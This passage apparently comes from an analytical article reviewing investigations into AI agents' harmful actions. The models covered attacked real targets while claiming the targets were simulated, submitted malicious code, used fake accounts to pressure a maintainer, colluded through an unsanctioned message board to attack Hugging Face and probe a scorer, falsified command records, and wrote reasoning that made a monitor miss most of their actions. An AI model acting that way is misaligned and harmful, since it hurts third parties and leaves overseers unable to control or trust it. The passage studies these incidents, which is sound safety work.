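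Although the model had been confident that it was authorised, it conceded that its actions were not permitted whenever Anthropic asked who had authorised them. On average, it gave a 25% probability that the company was real and unconnected to the exercise. Under the simple rule above, an agent with that belief would continue only if it gave the harm less than three times the weight of the progress. Opus 4.7 seems to have sincerely misjudged its permission, but it may also have been reckless.

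### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs that the models' written statements didn't match their internal states. It used natural language autoencoders and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. Some of these readings had a comparison group, but others did not:

| Model | Reading | Result | Comparison |
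|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Words of doubt, such as "perhaps", in sentences calling the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5 | Autoencoder indicates "this is real" while the reasoning refers to a simulation | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5 | Stable signs of rationalisation when it calls its actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
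| Internal research model | Stable signs of rationalisation when it continues after saying it would not attack real targets | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable sign in answers where it stopped |

The difference in doubt-related words is small, and it doesn't show that the model secretly believed the internet was real. A model that had inferred, but wasn't certain, that it was in a simulation might represent some doubt while writing that inference down. Matched sentences about other sincere but uncertain inferences would be a useful control.

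The 44 "real" signals seem more direct. Anthropic excluded cases where the nearby text used the word "real" or questioned the simulation, since that text could have influenced the autoencoder's description. But these descriptions can include made-up content, and they can be ambiguous. In one, a "real" checkout page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. To interpret the 19%, researchers would need to know how often the same signal appears when the model is working on simulated systems.

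Signs of rationalisation are also hard to separate from the text itself. If a model is writing an argument for continuing, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may be accurate without revealing a hidden motive. For the internal research model, the comparison with answers in which it stopped helps a little, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those there were. If there were only 15, a true rate of 5% would produce no signs about half the time. The stopping answers also contained no argument for continuing, so they can't rule out that the description only reflects the text.

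Anthropic says the internal evidence for Mythos 5 is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs. That seems right, especially since similar tools failed to improve predictions in CHIVE. Even without the internal readings, the separate judgements of the evidence, the follow-up questions and the resampling would have given Anthropic good reason to revise its account. The readings are mainly relevant to whether Mythos 5 was sincere, which is still unclear.

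Resampling did the most to change the explanation of what caused the actions. It showed that evidence that the internet was real didn't reliably deter Mythos 5, that the internal research model's decision to stop was unusual, and that Opus 4.7 responded to authorisation. The separate judgements and follow-up questions provided much of the evidence for biased reasoning. Anthropic says it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but it is most confident in graded results that compare different conditions.

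Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Whether newer models have improved

Anthropic then tested newer models in simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake. This was true in these tests, so the results don't show whether the newer models would recognise a real target.

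Training may have encouraged the models to assume that they were in a simulation. Much of their reinforcement learning takes place in simulated environments, where the assumption is true. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that assumption to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive actions. This behavior became less common during training, so Anthropic doesn't think that reward directly encouraged it. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

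Anthropic thinks it made a mistake by leaving out some training tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same intermediate checkpoint with a broader set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

A separate incident raises doubts about how far the September findings generalise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated a cyber evaluation in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

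AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even when told its target was a real person unrelated to the test, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In Anthropic's September experiment, an unambiguous statement had stopped the original attack. The two tests used different attacks and different wording, so they don't directly contradict each other, but investigators can no longer assume that a clear statement will reliably stop this model.

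Anthropic also replayed the AISI incident from a chosen point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

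Evaluation awareness could make these models more or less likely to take harmful actions. A model that believes its target is fake may see no harm in attacking it, while a model that believes someone is judging its conduct may be more careful. Researchers would need to measure these two beliefs separately. They could then inhibit each one in a newer model, with random edits for comparison, and see whether harmful actions became more or less common.

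### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

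The agents were taking a cybersecurity benchmark, and many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, though an observer might guess that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

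The agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI had not implemented the check they feared. So a false belief helps explain this incident too, but it was about how they would be graded, not whether their target was real. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

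Some agents also ran experiments for the group even though this risked failing their own tasks. This seems to count against a model in which each agent cared only about its own score. However, other agents often recruited those that were nearly out of time and told some of them that they could no longer earn a valid score, so the recruits may have believed they had little to lose.

Wijk and colleagues based their account on messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test its motives by resampling it. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of commands, although every case they found was small in scale.

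Wijk and colleagues' account depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, the same kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. But the agents' actions also support it, since they kept investigating the scorer after they had the answers. Researchers could test the account by resampling from a point before the agents joined the attack and telling them that the scorer checked only the final answer. If the account is right, most of the agents should submit the answers they already have and lose interest in Hugging Face.

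METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the company's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts.

METR's later publications about Anthropic address other questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's August report. A METR report published on 5 November is about how quickly Anthropic is developing AI and is separate from the incident investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by then, so the most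 detailed account of them still comes from Anthropic, which trained the models.
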